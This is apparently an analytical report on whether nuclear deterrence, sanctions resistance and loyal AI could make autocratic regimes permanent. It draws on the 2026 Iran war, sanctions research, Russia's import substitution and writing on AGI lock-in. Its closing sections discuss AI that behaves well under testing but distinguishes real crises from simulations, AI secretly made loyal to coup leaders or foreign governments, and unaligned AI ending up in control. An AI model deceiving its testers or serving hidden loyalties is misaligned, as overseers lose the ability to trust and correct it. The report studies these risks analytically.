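Although Iran could not defend its airspace, it could do great harm to its neighbours and the world economy. It fired hundreds of missiles and thousands of drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. Strikes on one gas complex disabled about 17% of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied natural gas, and repairs were expected to take three to five years. Despite the bombing, Iran still had up to 75% of its mobile missile launchers in May, according to press reports of American intelligence.

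Iran's greatest leverage came from the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed before the war. Iran stopped most of this traffic with a few mines and drone attacks, because insurers would no longer cover the ships, according to the Washington Examiner. It could close the strait without its conventional navy, most of which the United States had destroyed. The price of Brent crude oil rose from $72 a barrel just before the war to $118 at the end of March.

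On 7 April the two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire. Talks in Islamabad failed, and on 13 April the United States began to blockade Iranian ports. In May Trump announced an operation to help trapped ships leave the Gulf but paused it after two days, reportedly because Saudi Arabia refused to let American forces use its territory and airspace.

The memorandum that Trump and Iran's president signed on 17 June shows how much bargaining power Iran had kept. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States promised to end the blockade, allow Iranian oil sales and release frozen funds. A final deal would end all American sanctions and include a $300 billion reconstruction plan. Iran promised to do its best to give merchant ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days, and repeated its pledge not to build nuclear weapons. It would negotiate over enrichment later.

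The agreement soon broke down, partly because Iran believed it had won the right to control traffic through the strait. When tankers began using a route close to Oman, Iran attacked merchant ships. The United States resumed its strikes on 26 June and restored the blockade in July. In September, negotiators in New York discussed a deal to reopen the strait in exchange for lifting the blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). The talks had stalled by 23 November, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

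In early December Iran was attacking more ships, and American aircraft were bombing missile sites along the coast, according to International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). CBS News' *Live Updates* reported on 4 December that Iran's top security official had called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. Trump argued that the blockade was working well enough to make a deal unnecessary, and said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. The American military said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, so Iran could make the passage dangerous but not close it completely.

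Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations said after the April ceasefire that Iran had gained leverage over the strait that it lacked before the war. Iran had always bordered the strait and had threatened for decades to close it, but outsiders had doubted that it could. The threat did not prevent the attack in February, and Iran gained most of its bargaining power by closing the strait.

Danny Citrinowicz, a retired Israeli intelligence officer, thinks control of the strait could now discourage further attacks, according to Gulf News' *Four months after war began, Iran has emerged more militarised*. Iran's nuclear knowledge gives it a second bargaining tool, since it could still try to build a bomb. But American strikes resumed within days of the memorandum, so neither the strait nor nuclear knowledge has reliably protected Iran. Using the strait as a weapon is also expensive for Iran,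 because it sent about 90% of its oil exports through a single island in the Gulf.

### Whether only the bomb protects a regime

So far, nobody has invaded a nuclear-armed state to replace its government. The common lesson, which Takeyh states as "those who have the bomb do not get bombed," is false if taken literally, because Ukraine has struck Russia. Evan Cooper of the Stimson Center argues that the lesson of the war for other regimes is to build a bomb first and negotiate afterwards, and finds it telling that the Trump administration hardly talks of overthrowing North Korea's government.

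North Korea fits the lesson, but it also had artillery within range of Seoul and a Chinese promise of defence. Iran had missiles that could hurt American partners, but no ally willing to fight for it. Comparing the two countries therefore cannot isolate the effect of the bomb.

Most regimes without nuclear weapons also never face a foreign attempt to overthrow them. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 184 have no nuclear weapons. Even if foreign states had tried to overthrow twenty of those governments by force between 2003 and 2026, the average risk to each would have been under 0.5% a year. Most of these states are safe because they have allies, or because no powerful country has a strong reason to attack them. The five attacks in the table are therefore weak evidence of the risk to most of these states, but better evidence of the risk to regimes with powerful enemies.

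Regimes without nuclear weapons can also survive an attack. Russia tried to capture Kyiv in 2022, and Ukraine's government survived with a large army and foreign weapons. Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s, and many people believe keeping them would have prevented the invasion. The cases of Ukraine and Iran suggest that nuclear weapons may matter more for avoiding a war than for surviving one.

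Trying to build a bomb is itself dangerous. Khamenei expanded Iran's nuclear programme step by step but never ordered a weapon, so his enemies had a reason to attack and he had no bomb to deter them. Suppose a regime's risk of attack is 1% a year without a nuclear programme and 10% a year during the five years it needs to build a bomb. Its chance of being attacked in those five years is about 41%. Without a programme, it would take about 52 years to reach the same risk. But if its enemies are already so hostile that the risk without a programme is 5% a year, it would take only about ten years, which makes building the bomb look much more attractive.

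The dangerous period may now last longer than five years. Israeli officials speak of "mowing the grass", which means bombing Iran repeatedly to stop it from rebuilding. Takeyh expects Iran to respond by replacing its large underground plants with many small, hidden workshops, in the hope that foreign spies and satellites will miss at least one.

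## Sanctions against autocracies and import substitution, 1990 to 2026

Governments that do not want to bomb or invade a hostile autocracy usually turn to sanctions. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) counts about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, roughly three times as many as a decade earlier. Democracies impose sanctions more often than autocracies do, and autocracies are much more likely to be the targets. If sanctions seldom end even regimes that depend on trade, they would pose little threat to a regime with its own robot factories.

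### How sanctions could bring down an autocracy

Suppose Tarsia's nine generals, one of whom is president, split $9 billion a year from oil equally, and each uses his share to pay the officers who follow him. An embargo then halves the total. If the president cuts every share by half, the other eight generals all have a reason to get rid of him. But he could instead dismiss four of them and pay himself and the other four $900 million each. The embargo threatens him only if the generals who lose out can act together before the police arrest them. Even then, they might replace him with one of their own and keep the regime.

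Sanctions are also supposed to anger ordinary people and weaken the army. Each effect depends on conditions that rulers can influence.

| Intended effect | What it requires | How rulers can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Less money for patronage | The regime cannot replace the lost income | Find new buyers, borrow, raise taxes or seize property |
| A split in the elite | The losers can organise, and expect to do better under a new government | Pay the most dangerous people first and watch the rest |
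| Popular anger | People blame the government, and the police cannot keep them off the streets | Blame foreigners, control the news and use force |
| Weaker armed forces | The missing goods have no substitute, and an enemy or rebels can exploit the weakness | Smuggle, stockpile or switch suppliers |

*How do target leaders survive economic sanctions?* argues that sanctions encourage insecure rulers to seize property. Rulers can use what they seize to replace lost income and reward loyal supporters.

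Sanctions also tend to reduce a country's output by less than the value of the trade they affect. The Kiel Institute estimates from global data since 1920 that sanctions on trade worth 1% of a country's output reduce that output by about 0.3 percentage points, according to the German science news service idw. If the effect is proportional, sanctions on trade worth 10% of output would reduce output by about 3%.

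### Counting successes

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues, 2007), the best-known count of sanctions outcomes, covers 174 cases since the First World War. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, and counts a case as a success if it scores at least 3 on both. About 34% of cases succeeded. The rate was 51% when the sender wanted a modest change of policy and 31% when it wanted a new government or a move to democracy.

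Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* reports that Robert Pape had already reviewed an earlier edition, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. Pape concluded that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the 40. In eight others the target had not given in, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. That left five successes, or 4.3% of the cases, the figure given in *Sanctions Effectiveness*, a set of university course notes.

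Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the book's co-authors, challenged this recount, and the exchange continued in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides asked different questions. Elliott and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, often alongside other pressure, while Pape asked whether sanctions could replace force. Pape's standard is harsh for judging sanctions in general, but it is more relevant to a nuclear-armed regime, whose enemies cannot safely back up an embargo with an invasion.

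The Global Sanctions Data Base, the newest large collection, covers 1,547 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2023. Felbermayr and colleagues report that about 40% of the cases that cited human rights ended in total or partial success, and about another 40% were still running. In 95 cases the sender's stated aims included destabilising a regime, and these failed more often than they succeeded. Such cases made up over a fifth of the total in the 1950s but have since become rare.

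The database relies on official statements, mostly from the governments that imposed the sanctions. A government that wants to resume trade after many years may call a small concession a success. It may also publicly demand better treatment of prisoners when it wants to overthrow the regime. The human rights figure is therefore probably too high, and the number of attempts to destabilise regimes is probably too low.

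### Threats that never become sanctions

Counts of imposed sanctions also miss the targets that gave in when threatened. Suppose a sender threatens 100 governments with sanctions. Thirty change their policy at once, ten doubt the threat and give in only after sanctions are imposed, and 60 never give in. A study of only the 70 sanctioned governments would find ten successes, a rate of 14%, although the sender got its way with 40 of the 100 it threatened.

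Felbermayr and colleagues describe a second data set that includes threats as well as imposed sanctions. Targets changed their policies in more than half of its cases. The true figure could be higher, because some governments avoid actions that would obviously bring sanctions, so nobody needs to threaten them.

This correction matters much less for regime change. A government may release a prisoner or drop a tariff to avoid sanctions, but few rulers would give up power because of a threat to their exports.

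### Which rulers are vulnerable

Some researchers have studied whether leaders under sanctions lose office sooner, rather than whether sanctions achieve their stated aims. *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (Marinov 2005) compared leaders in many countries over several decades and found that economic pressure raised a leader's risk of losing power in a given year by about 28%, for example from 10% to 12.8%.

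Governments may choose to put pressure on leaders who are already in trouble, which could make sanctions look more effective than they are. Amanda Licht allowed for this in *Hazards or Hassles* (2015), used better data on how leaders fell, and found a considerably smaller effect, concluding that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets. Both studies are about leaders, so even a large effect would not show that regimes fell.

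Regime type seems to matter as well. In *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright studied autocracies between 1960 and 1997, and also corrected for how senders choose targets. Sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to lose power, through both coups and regular means, but had little effect on the leaders of single-party and military regimes.

Their explanation is that personal dictators often buy loyalty with money from abroad, such as export taxes or aid, and have weak institutions for raising more at home. A ruling party or an officer corps can collect other taxes and give the money to its supporters and police. Geddes and colleagues found that personal dictators and their regimes fall at similar rates, so sanctions may be more likely to end this kind of regime than any other.

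That would count against the argument that AI makes a regime safe by reducing its need for supporters. A ruler who dismissed most of the party and army might gain control but lose the institutions that help regimes survive a fall in income. However, the evidence comes from regimes that needed people to collect their taxes, and automated tax collection might partly make up for the loss of those institutions.

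### Russia's economy under sanctions

Russia has more nuclear weapons than any other country, and no other nuclear power of its size has faced such broad sanctions. Western governments first restricted its access to loans, arms and oil technology in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. The International Monetary Fund estimated that these measures, together with Russia's ban on Western food, initially reduced the country's output by about 1–1.5%. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the same governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, banned exports of advanced technology to Russia, and later restricted its oil sales.

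In April 2022 the IMF expected Russia's output to fall by 8.5% that year. Output fell much less than that, then grew rapidly. The table's figures for 2022–2025 come from Russia's statistical office and central bank. Those for 2026 come from *Заявление Председателя Банка России Эльвиры Набиуллиной по итогам заседания Совета директоров* (2026), a statement by the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina.

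| Year | Growth in output | Inflation at year end | Central bank interest rate at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About −1% | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| 2023 | About 4% | 7.4% | 16% |
| 2024 | Over 4% | 9.5% | 21% |
| 2025 | About 1% | 5.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 0.5–1.0% (forecast) | 7.1–7.6% (forecast) | 14% (October) |

Much of the growth in 2023 and 2024 came from making weapons and paying soldiers. A tank destroyed a week after it leaves the factory adds as much to measured output as a machine of the same price that lasts twenty years, so the figures make the economy look healthier than it is.

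Growth has since slowed sharply. *Russia Chartbook* (2026), from the Ukrainian research centre KSE Institute, puts it at 1.0% in the third quarter of 2026. The central bank began cutting interest rates in June 2025 but has paused at 14%, and it expects them to average 12.5–13.5% in 2027, according to trend.at's *Russische Zentralbank hält Leitzins bei 14,0 %* (2026). With inflation just under 7%, a firm that borrows at 14% to build a factory to replace imports needs a very good return to justify the loan.

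Sanctions are only one cause of the inflation. Nabiullina blamed part of it on a temporary loss of production capacity in some industries, but didn't say what caused the loss. KSE Institute mentions Ukraine's strikes on refineries and transport. The war also takes workers and materials from the rest of the economy.

### Oil and the limits of an embargo

The European Union stopped most seaborne imports of Russian crude oil in December 2022, more than nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine. By early 2023, China and India were taking about 75% of Russia's crude exports, up from 26% in 2021. *International Economic Sanctions* (2025), a review of cases since the 1930s, concludes that such gradual escalation, together with weak enforcement, gives a target time to adapt.

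Russia sells much of its oil through a shadow fleet, mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. KSE Institute estimates that these ships carried 67% of its seaborne oil exports in October 2026. Russian oil sold that month for an average of $102.70 a barrel, a discount of $22.30. At 6.8 million barrels a day, the discount was worth about $4.7 billion, though sanctions may not explain all of it. Russia still earned $21.1 billion from oil that month.

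Prices were this high mainly because of the war with Iran. Kommersant's *Нефтегазовые доходы бюджета выросли в ноябре на 45% год к году* (2026) shows that the oil price Russia uses to calculate taxes was $101.50 in October, up from $53.70 a year earlier. Budget revenue from oil and gas in November rose by 45% from a year earlier, to 768.6 billion roubles, about a fifth of the state's income, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026).

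Revenue rose only half as fast as the oil price, partly because the state pays refiners more to keep fuel cheap at home when export prices rise. In the first eleven months of 2026, oil and gas revenue was still 10% lower than a year earlier, according to Haberler's *Rusya'nın petrol ve doğal gaz geliri kasımda yüzde 45 artışla 769 milyar* (2026). The central bank expects Russian oil to average only $55 a barrel in 2027. Russia's budget therefore depends on a price it cannot control, as the Soviet budget did in 1985.

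Nuclear weapons probably help Russia keep selling oil. The United States blockaded Iran's ports in 2026, but stopping all of Russia's tankers by force would mean confronting a nuclear power at sea. Western governments have mostly relied on fines, blacklists and occasional boardings, so willing buyers and shipowners can still trade. Premise 2 of the argument for immunity can therefore support premise 3, since a country that others are afraid to blockade needs less self-sufficiency.

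Western pressure may also weaken for political reasons. Peez (2026), in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide*, finds that the United States and the European Union now coordinate their sanctions much less, while likely targets are moving away from the dollar.

Sanctions have not split the Russian elite so far. The most serious challenge to President Putin was the one-day mutiny by Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries in June 2023, which grew out of a quarrel with the army over the war. Unemployment fell to around 2%. Businessmen who lost villas in Europe had little chance of keeping their Russian companies if they turned against the government. In 2023 the state also took control of the Russian businesses of Danone and Carlsberg, which it could then hand to loyal managers.

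Western governments mainly demanded that Russia leave Ukraine, not that Putin resign. The case therefore shows that a large nuclear power can continue a war under heavy sanctions. It is weaker evidence about how Russia would respond to a complete embargo that China and India also joined.

### Made in Russia or bought through China

When Russia stops importing a product from the West, it may have replaced it with a domestic one, or it may be getting it by another route. Chinese customs figures show that exports to Russia rose from about $68 billion in 2021 to $116 billion in 2024, then fell to around $103 billion in 2025. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues estimate in *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* that the cost of trading with Russia fell for China, India and Turkey after the invasion. They think this could offset the effects of Western sanctions, or even leave Russia better off.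 Russia seems unlikely to be better off in advanced machinery, since it could have bought from China before 2022 and often chose not to.

Official claims about import substitution can hide continued dependence on foreign suppliers. The Moskvich 3, a car sold from 2022 under a revived Soviet brand, was a Chinese model assembled in a former Renault factory in Moscow.

#### Aircraft

Passenger aircraft are the clearest test because a regulator must approve every important part. Denis Manturov, a first deputy prime minister, said in June 2026 that nearly all Russian aircraft and helicopters had used imported systems, as Kashevarova reports in *Мантуров об импортозамещении авиатехники*. He also said it takes three years to get from ore to a finished aircraft.

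In March, Russia's aviation authority still planned to certify three airliners with Russian parts during 2026, according to Gertsen's *Росавиация назвала сроки сертификации МС-21, SJ-100 и Ил-114-300* (2026). By October, the government had postponed the certification and first deliveries of two of them, the SJ-100 and the larger MC-21, to 2027, according to Prime's *Сертификация самолетов МС-21 и SJ-100 запланирована на 2027 год* (2026).

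Ilyukhin (2026) reports in *В Росавиации рассказали о сертификационных испытаниях Superjet и МС-21* that the SJ-100 had completed 79% of its certification tests and the MC-21 only 38%. A month later, the state company Rostec said the MC-21 had made more than 60% of the necessary flights (Kommersant, *Самолет МС-21 выполнил более 60% полетов по программе сертификации*, 2026). The two MC-21 figures may measure different things, but the lower one comes from the regulator that has to issue the certificate.

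Russia has made progress with aircraft engines. The PD-8, which replaces a French-Russian engine on the SJ-100, is certified, and the manufacturer delivered the first two production engines in August, according to Karpenko (2026), in *Импортозамещенный SJ-100 может быть сертифицирован в I квартале 2027 года*. Meanwhile, Russian airlines have kept flying Boeing and Airbus jets with parts that traders buy through third countries.

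#### Machine tools and electronics

Machine tools cut and shape metal, so a country needs them to make almost everything else, including more machine tools. Before 2022, Russia bought most of its computer-controlled machine tools abroad, and its missile factories relied heavily on equipment from Germany, Japan and other rich countries. Chinese shipments of these machines to Russia rose about tenfold between the invasion of Ukraine and the summer of 2023. Russian firms now make more machines than before, but many still depend on foreign controllers, bearings and spindles.

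In her October statement, Nabiullina described a similar mixture across the economy, citing rising production and rising imports of investment goods as signs that investment was recovering. If Russian machines were simply replacing foreign ones, imports would be more likely to fall.

Electronics have been harder to replace. Russian companies designed the Elbrus and Baikal processors, but a Taiwanese factory made them until it stopped in 2022. Russia's own plants can mass-produce only much older chips. The army therefore still uses foreign components, many of which arrive through China and Hong Kong. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova et al., 2024) found that Russia's imports of goods with important military uses were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. However, those goods cost more and took longer to obtain.

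#### Food

Import substitution has worked best in farming. Russia banned most meat, dairy products, fruit and vegetables from Western countries in August 2014, and its farmers soon met almost all domestic demand for pork and poultry. But the economists Natalya Volchkova and Polina Kuznetsova estimated in 2019 that the ban cost Russian consumers about 445 billion roubles a year in higher prices, or 3,000 roubles per person, and that most of this money went to domestic producers.

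Trade sanctions also raised output in some Iranian farming sectors, by up to 30%, according to research that Felbermayr and colleagues cite. Both countries already had land, farmers and a large home market, so they mostly had to expand existing industries.

Even in food, import substitution only moved some of Russia's dependence to an earlier stage of production. Russia grows its own sugar beet, but in the early 2020s its farmers still bought nearly all the seed abroad. Poultry farms also relied on foreign breeding stock.

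| Sector | What Russia makes | What it gets through China or other countries | What it still struggles to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Airframes, engines and some systems | Spare parts for Western jets | Certified airliners in large numbers |
| Machine tools | Simpler machines, and some advanced models with foreign parts | Most advanced machines | Precision components and controllers |
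| Electronics | Older chips and its own processor designs | Modern chips and components | Factories for modern chips |
| Food | Grain, meat, sugar and vegetable oil | Fruit and some dairy products | Some seeds and breeding stock |

### What AI can speed up

AI is useful for the parts of import substitution done on a computer. When Western software companies left Russia in 2022, their customers had to rewrite databases, accounting systems and industrial programs, and AI tools can now write and test much of that code. They can also translate foreign manuals, search patents and suggest designs. Sanctions do little to prevent this, because engineers can download openly published models. It is unclear how much AI has contributed to Russia's import substitution so far, because companies rarely separate its effect from the work of their own staff.

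Reverse engineering involves both computer work and factory work. An engineer can scan a turbine blade and use AI to turn the scan into a precise drawing. But the drawing does not show how quickly the original maker cooled the metal, and a blade with the right shape may still break if its crystal structure is wrong. Satsuma's engineers had a similar problem with their steam engine in 1855.

A lack of materials can delay a design that is otherwise finished. The United States cut off supplies of the carbon-fibre materials for the MC-21's wing in early 2019, and the first aircraft with a wing made of Russian composites did not fly until December 2021. Producers had to develop the fibres and resins and then prove that each batch was strong enough. AI can suggest promising recipes, but people still have to make samples and test their strength.

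Suppose a replacement engine takes ten years to develop, with three for design and seven for tooling, materials, tests and certification. If AI makes the design work ten times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes 7.3 years. To finish in five years, the country would also have to cut the remaining work from seven years to 4.7.

More capable AI might replace many physical tests with simulations, and robots might build tools and run factories around the clock. These are projections, and neither has yet been shown on a large scale in Russia's aircraft programme. A regulator would also have to trust the simulations, and a regime in a hurry might lower the standard for approval instead. That would endanger passengers, but the regime might accept it for drones and missiles, which do not need to last twenty years.

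## How writers on AI came to argue that regimes could become permanent, 2005 to 2026

The writers who first argued that a dictatorship might last for thousands of years wanted to know why rulers who still had all the weapons they needed had given up power, and their answer started from the Soviet collapse. They paid little attention to embargoes or imported machine tools. AI later became central to the argument as a possible replacement for people who might lose faith or refuse orders.

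### Caplan's dilemma

In October 2005, on the blog Econlib (2005), the American economist Bryan Caplan described a forthcoming chapter about totalitarian regimes, which demand complete obedience in nearly every part of life. Totalitarian rule at its worst had not lasted long. Nazi Germany survived for less than 13 years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asked whether such rule is inherently short-lived or whether the world had been lucky and future dictators could learn to make it last.

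Caplan thought these regimes faced a dilemma. To last, a regime needs successors who still believe in it, but while freer countries exist, it must expose its future leaders to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously behind. North Korea has mostly chosen to keep foreign ideas out and accept backwardness. Nuclear weapons make that choice safer, since a country that can retaliate with them can fall a long way behind before its rivals dare to attack.

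The finished chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008), argued that Soviet party members lost faith because people in freer societies were obviously "richer and happier". A world government worried Caplan most, since it would leave no freer country for comparison. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Caplan thought fear of climate change or engineered pandemics could lead governments to band together and watch their populations closely, until the union became totalitarian.

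Caplan (1994) had already used a similar argument in *Totalitarianism* to explain the decline of serfdom. Medieval lords granted charters to cities because the cities were profitable, and serfs then saw that a richer and freer life was possible. A single central government might have recognised the danger, but competing local rulers took the money. The cities also offered serfs work and legal freedom, however, so it is hard to tell how much their example alone contributed to serfdom's decline.

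Officials may care more about how foreign officials live than about how foreigners live in general. PONARS's *How the Soviet Elite Lost Faith in Socialism in the 1980s* (2014) tells of a Soviet minister who visits Honduras in 1964, where his counterpart shows off a limousine and talks about his children at Ivy League universities. The visitor isn't impressed, because many Hondurans are starving, while Soviet citizens live twenty years longer and their country has put the first man in space. By the 1980s the Soviet elite had lost this confidence. A regime enriched by AI could easily buy its officials limousines, but restoring their pride might be harder.

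Caplan also blamed the leaders' characters. In a 2010 Econlib post, he called Gorbachev's generation too half-hearted to keep power and claimed that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and survived. Another Econlib discussion suggests that leaders soften because revolutions bring ruthless believers to the top, while established regimes attract cautious careerists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. Caplan expects hereditary dictators to be the most willing to give up power peacefully, but this fits North Korea's third Kim badly. The theory is also hard to test, because anyone who lost power can be called too soft afterwards.

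### How AGI could preserve a regime's goals

Of all technologies, Caplan most feared any that would solve the problem of succession. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that AGI could solve it. They assumed AI that could perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, which is stronger than the usual definition of AGI because it includes physical work.

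A regime could store its aims in an AI system instead of relying on each generation to teach the next. Unlike a written constitution, the system could answer questions its creators never considered. For each hard case, the regime would start a fresh copy of the original system, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. The copy would have no memory of earlier cases that might have changed its values.

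Keeping several copies protects against damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next repair, independently of the others, and the regime follows the majority. The chance of a corrupted majority is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. But a majority vote cannot correct a fault that every copy had from the start.

AI systems that run an army or a laboratory have to learn, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting these systems often, testing them in simulated crises and having less experienced copies supervise them. A very cautious regime could also ban research that might change its AI's goals, even if this stopped progress in philosophy or technology.

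The paper then considers why past governments were unstable, citing an estimate that curing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators must therefore lose power for reasons other than ageing. Some fall because soldiers or security forces rebel or let a rebellion succeed. AI that stayed loyal would rule this out, but a rebellion could still succeed against loyal forces unless the regime were much stronger than its population.

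In the most extreme case the paper discusses, a separate AI would watch each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that the paper considers roughly equal to a human brain's, or nearly $88,000 a year for each person watched. The paper reports that computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years at those rates, the yearly cost per person would be roughly $300 to $15,000.

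### What the argument assumes about rivals

*AGI and Lock-in* lists invasion and unflattering comparisons with foreigners among the past causes of instability, but its main answer to these threats is a world without independent rivals. The institution it describes has "uncontested military and economic dominance", or the support of a large majority of the world's economic and military powers. The paper does not show that a fortified state among hostile rivals would be equally safe.

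Dominance also makes it easier to keep the AI loyal. A dominant institution could spend years checking each system, because it could stop anyone else from using faster, less reliable ones. It could even halt technological progress. A state with rivals would fall behind if it did either. To keep up, it would have to retrain its AI and expose it to new science and foreign ideas. Each change might weaken the AI's loyalty, so Caplan's dilemma would apply to machines as well as to future leaders.

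80,000 Hours does consider a regime that controls only one large country. It could invent, buy, copy or steal the technology it needed, and 80,000 Hours thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the distant future. But it doesn't explain how such a regime would keep powerful rivals out. Its rough estimate of the risk of stable totalitarianism over the next century multiplies three guesses:

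- a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible
- a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use it
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

The result is about 0.3%. If a regime needed only to deter its rivals, the last guess might be too low, and raising it to 20% would bring the result to 1.25%. 80,000 Hours is very unsure of all three figures, and its 0.3% estimate partly reflects an expectation that other countries would resist.

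Caplan's figures are also a poor guide to the safety of a single state, because they concern a world government. 80,000 Hours quotes him as giving a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. The chance falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. Much of this difference follows from the definition of a world government, which can hardly exist alongside some 200 independent countries.

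*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* restated the concern in 2025, arguing that explosive growth could produce a global government, either because one country or coalition outgrew the rest or because the major powers agreed to form one. Since that government would face no competing states, its constitution might last for an extremely long time.

But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes how AI might help a single state, by letting its government commit irrevocably to retaliate after an attack with weapons of mass destruction. Officers could then no longer refuse to launch, though a false alarm would be as dangerous as under North Korea's law on automatic strikes. A 2026 draft on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists deterrence as the first requirement for a lasting dictatorship. For a state with rivals, deterrence is a more realistic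 starting point than world dominance.

### If machines had replaced soldiers, officials and workers

The Soviet Union and South Africa are counterexamples to the idea that nuclear weapons make a regime permanent. Defenders of the AI argument can reply that both regimes depended on people who stopped cooperating. We can test this reply by imagining that loyal AI had done the work of their soldiers, police, officials and workers, while the top leaders were still human and the economies were no richer than they really were. Keeping the economies the same separates the effect of loyalty from the effect of any growth that AI might bring.

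| Pressure on the regime | Where it mattered | With loyal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Troops reluctant to shoot | Soviet Union | Gone, though a minister could still call off an attack |
| Missing conscripts | South Africa | Gone |
| Strikes in mines and fuel plants | South Africa | Gone |
| Local officials withholding taxes | Soviet Union | Gone, if the machines answered to Moscow |
| Revolt in the townships | South Africa | Easier to suppress, but still likely to worry foreign lenders |
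| Coup by insiders | Soviet Union | Needs fewer people, but they must control the AI |
| Lack of foreign currency and credit | Both | Remains |
| Leaders who change their minds | Both | Remains |
| Split within the elite | Both | Remains, as a dispute over who commands the machines |

Automation would have changed more in South Africa. Robots would have removed the leverage that Black workers had in the mines, factories and fuel plants, and machines could have patrolled the townships in place of white conscripts. Foreign banks might still have refused to lend, and the fading Soviet threat would still have made a settlement look safer to de Klerk. But a government that needed neither Black workers nor conscripts would have had much less reason to negotiate, and it could probably have lasted many more years.

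The Soviet collapse depended more on decisions at the top. Gorbachev chose to weaken the party, and Yazov, one of the plotters, called off the troops in August 1991. Machines would have obeyed the order to withdraw just as they would an order to attack. A 1991 article in The New York Review of Books made a similar point by comparing Moscow with Beijing in 1989, where Deng Xiaoping sided with the hardliners and had just enough authority to overcome divisions in the army. The article suggested that the communist system might have survived if Gorbachev had joined the Moscow plotters.

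Loyal AI could make a leader's change of mind more dangerous to the regime. An official who disliked Gorbachev's reforms could delay them or join a plot. A machine loyal only to the leader would carry them out at once, even if they ended the party's rule. A regime could try to prevent this by making its machines loyal to a fixed set of rules, but the rules would have to specify who could interpret them. In August 1991, the Soviet machines would have had to choose whether to obey Gorbachev, the ministers who had confined him, or Yeltsin, Russia's elected president. If rival leaders controlled different machines, an elite split could become a civil war.

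The effect on public finances would have been mixed. Machines could have collected taxes for Moscow after local officials changed sides, but they could not have raised the oil price or made a foreign bank renew a loan. They would also have needed electricity, repairs and new chips. But Soviet leaders who no longer needed their workers would have had less to fear from a shortage of imported grain, though people in the cities would have suffered just as much.

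Harrison's model of the Soviet economy shows how long automation might let a regime sustain rising military spending. Suppose the minimum needs for military spending, investment and consumption use up all output, and automation then lets the government cut consumption by an amount equal to 20% of output. Military spending could rise from 15% to 35% of output before the three needs together exceeded output. If military spending grew by 3% a year and output by 2%, it would reach that limit in about 87 years. But if a rival's economy grew by 20% a year, and the regime raised military spending at the same rate while its own output grew by 10%, it would reach the limit in less than ten. Replacing workers would therefore help only briefly if a regime was quickly falling behind a rival and still trying to match its weapons.

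### The objection about loyalty

As of late 2026, methods for aligning AI, which means making it pursue the goals its developers intend, still could not guarantee that an AI would stay loyal. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that people knew less about how to predict and control advanced AI than other humans. They expected that enough time and effort could solve alignment for human-level AI, but they did not claim this would happen before AGI was widely used.

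Testing an AI's loyalty is difficult because it might behave well in every situation its testers can create and badly in one they cannot. An hour-long riot is easy to simulate, but a revolution that develops over months is much harder, and a disloyal system might be able to tell a real one from a simulation. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests closely supervising the AI whenever it meets something new, or using tools that read its internal computations. Close supervision would be hardest to provide in a sudden crisis, when the regime most needed its machines to act quickly.

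Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the leaders of an AI project could secretly make AI systems, including military robots, loyal to themselves. If a regime buys or steals its AI from abroad, the systems might be secretly loyal to a foreign government. That government could then take control of the regime's army without invading, and nuclear weapons would offer little protection if the regime did not know whom its machines obeyed.

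If AI systems obeyed nobody, the regime would probably lose power as well, but its subjects might be no freer. Finnveden and colleagues think that a failure to align AGI would more likely leave AI systems in control than return the world to ordinary human politics.

Defenders can answer that human loyalty is not guaranteed either, so an AI army would only need to be more reliable than officers like those who refused to fire on crowds. But copies of one AI are harder to compare with people because they can fail together. If each of 1,000 officers has an independent 1% chance of rebelling in a given year, about ten will rebel, and the others can arrest them. If 1,000 copies of one AI have a 1% yearly chance of all rebelling because of a shared flaw, the regime is safe in most years, but the chance of at least one mass rebellion within a century is about 63%. Using several designs would reduce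 this danger, though the regime would then need to be sure that they would all take the same side in a crisis.

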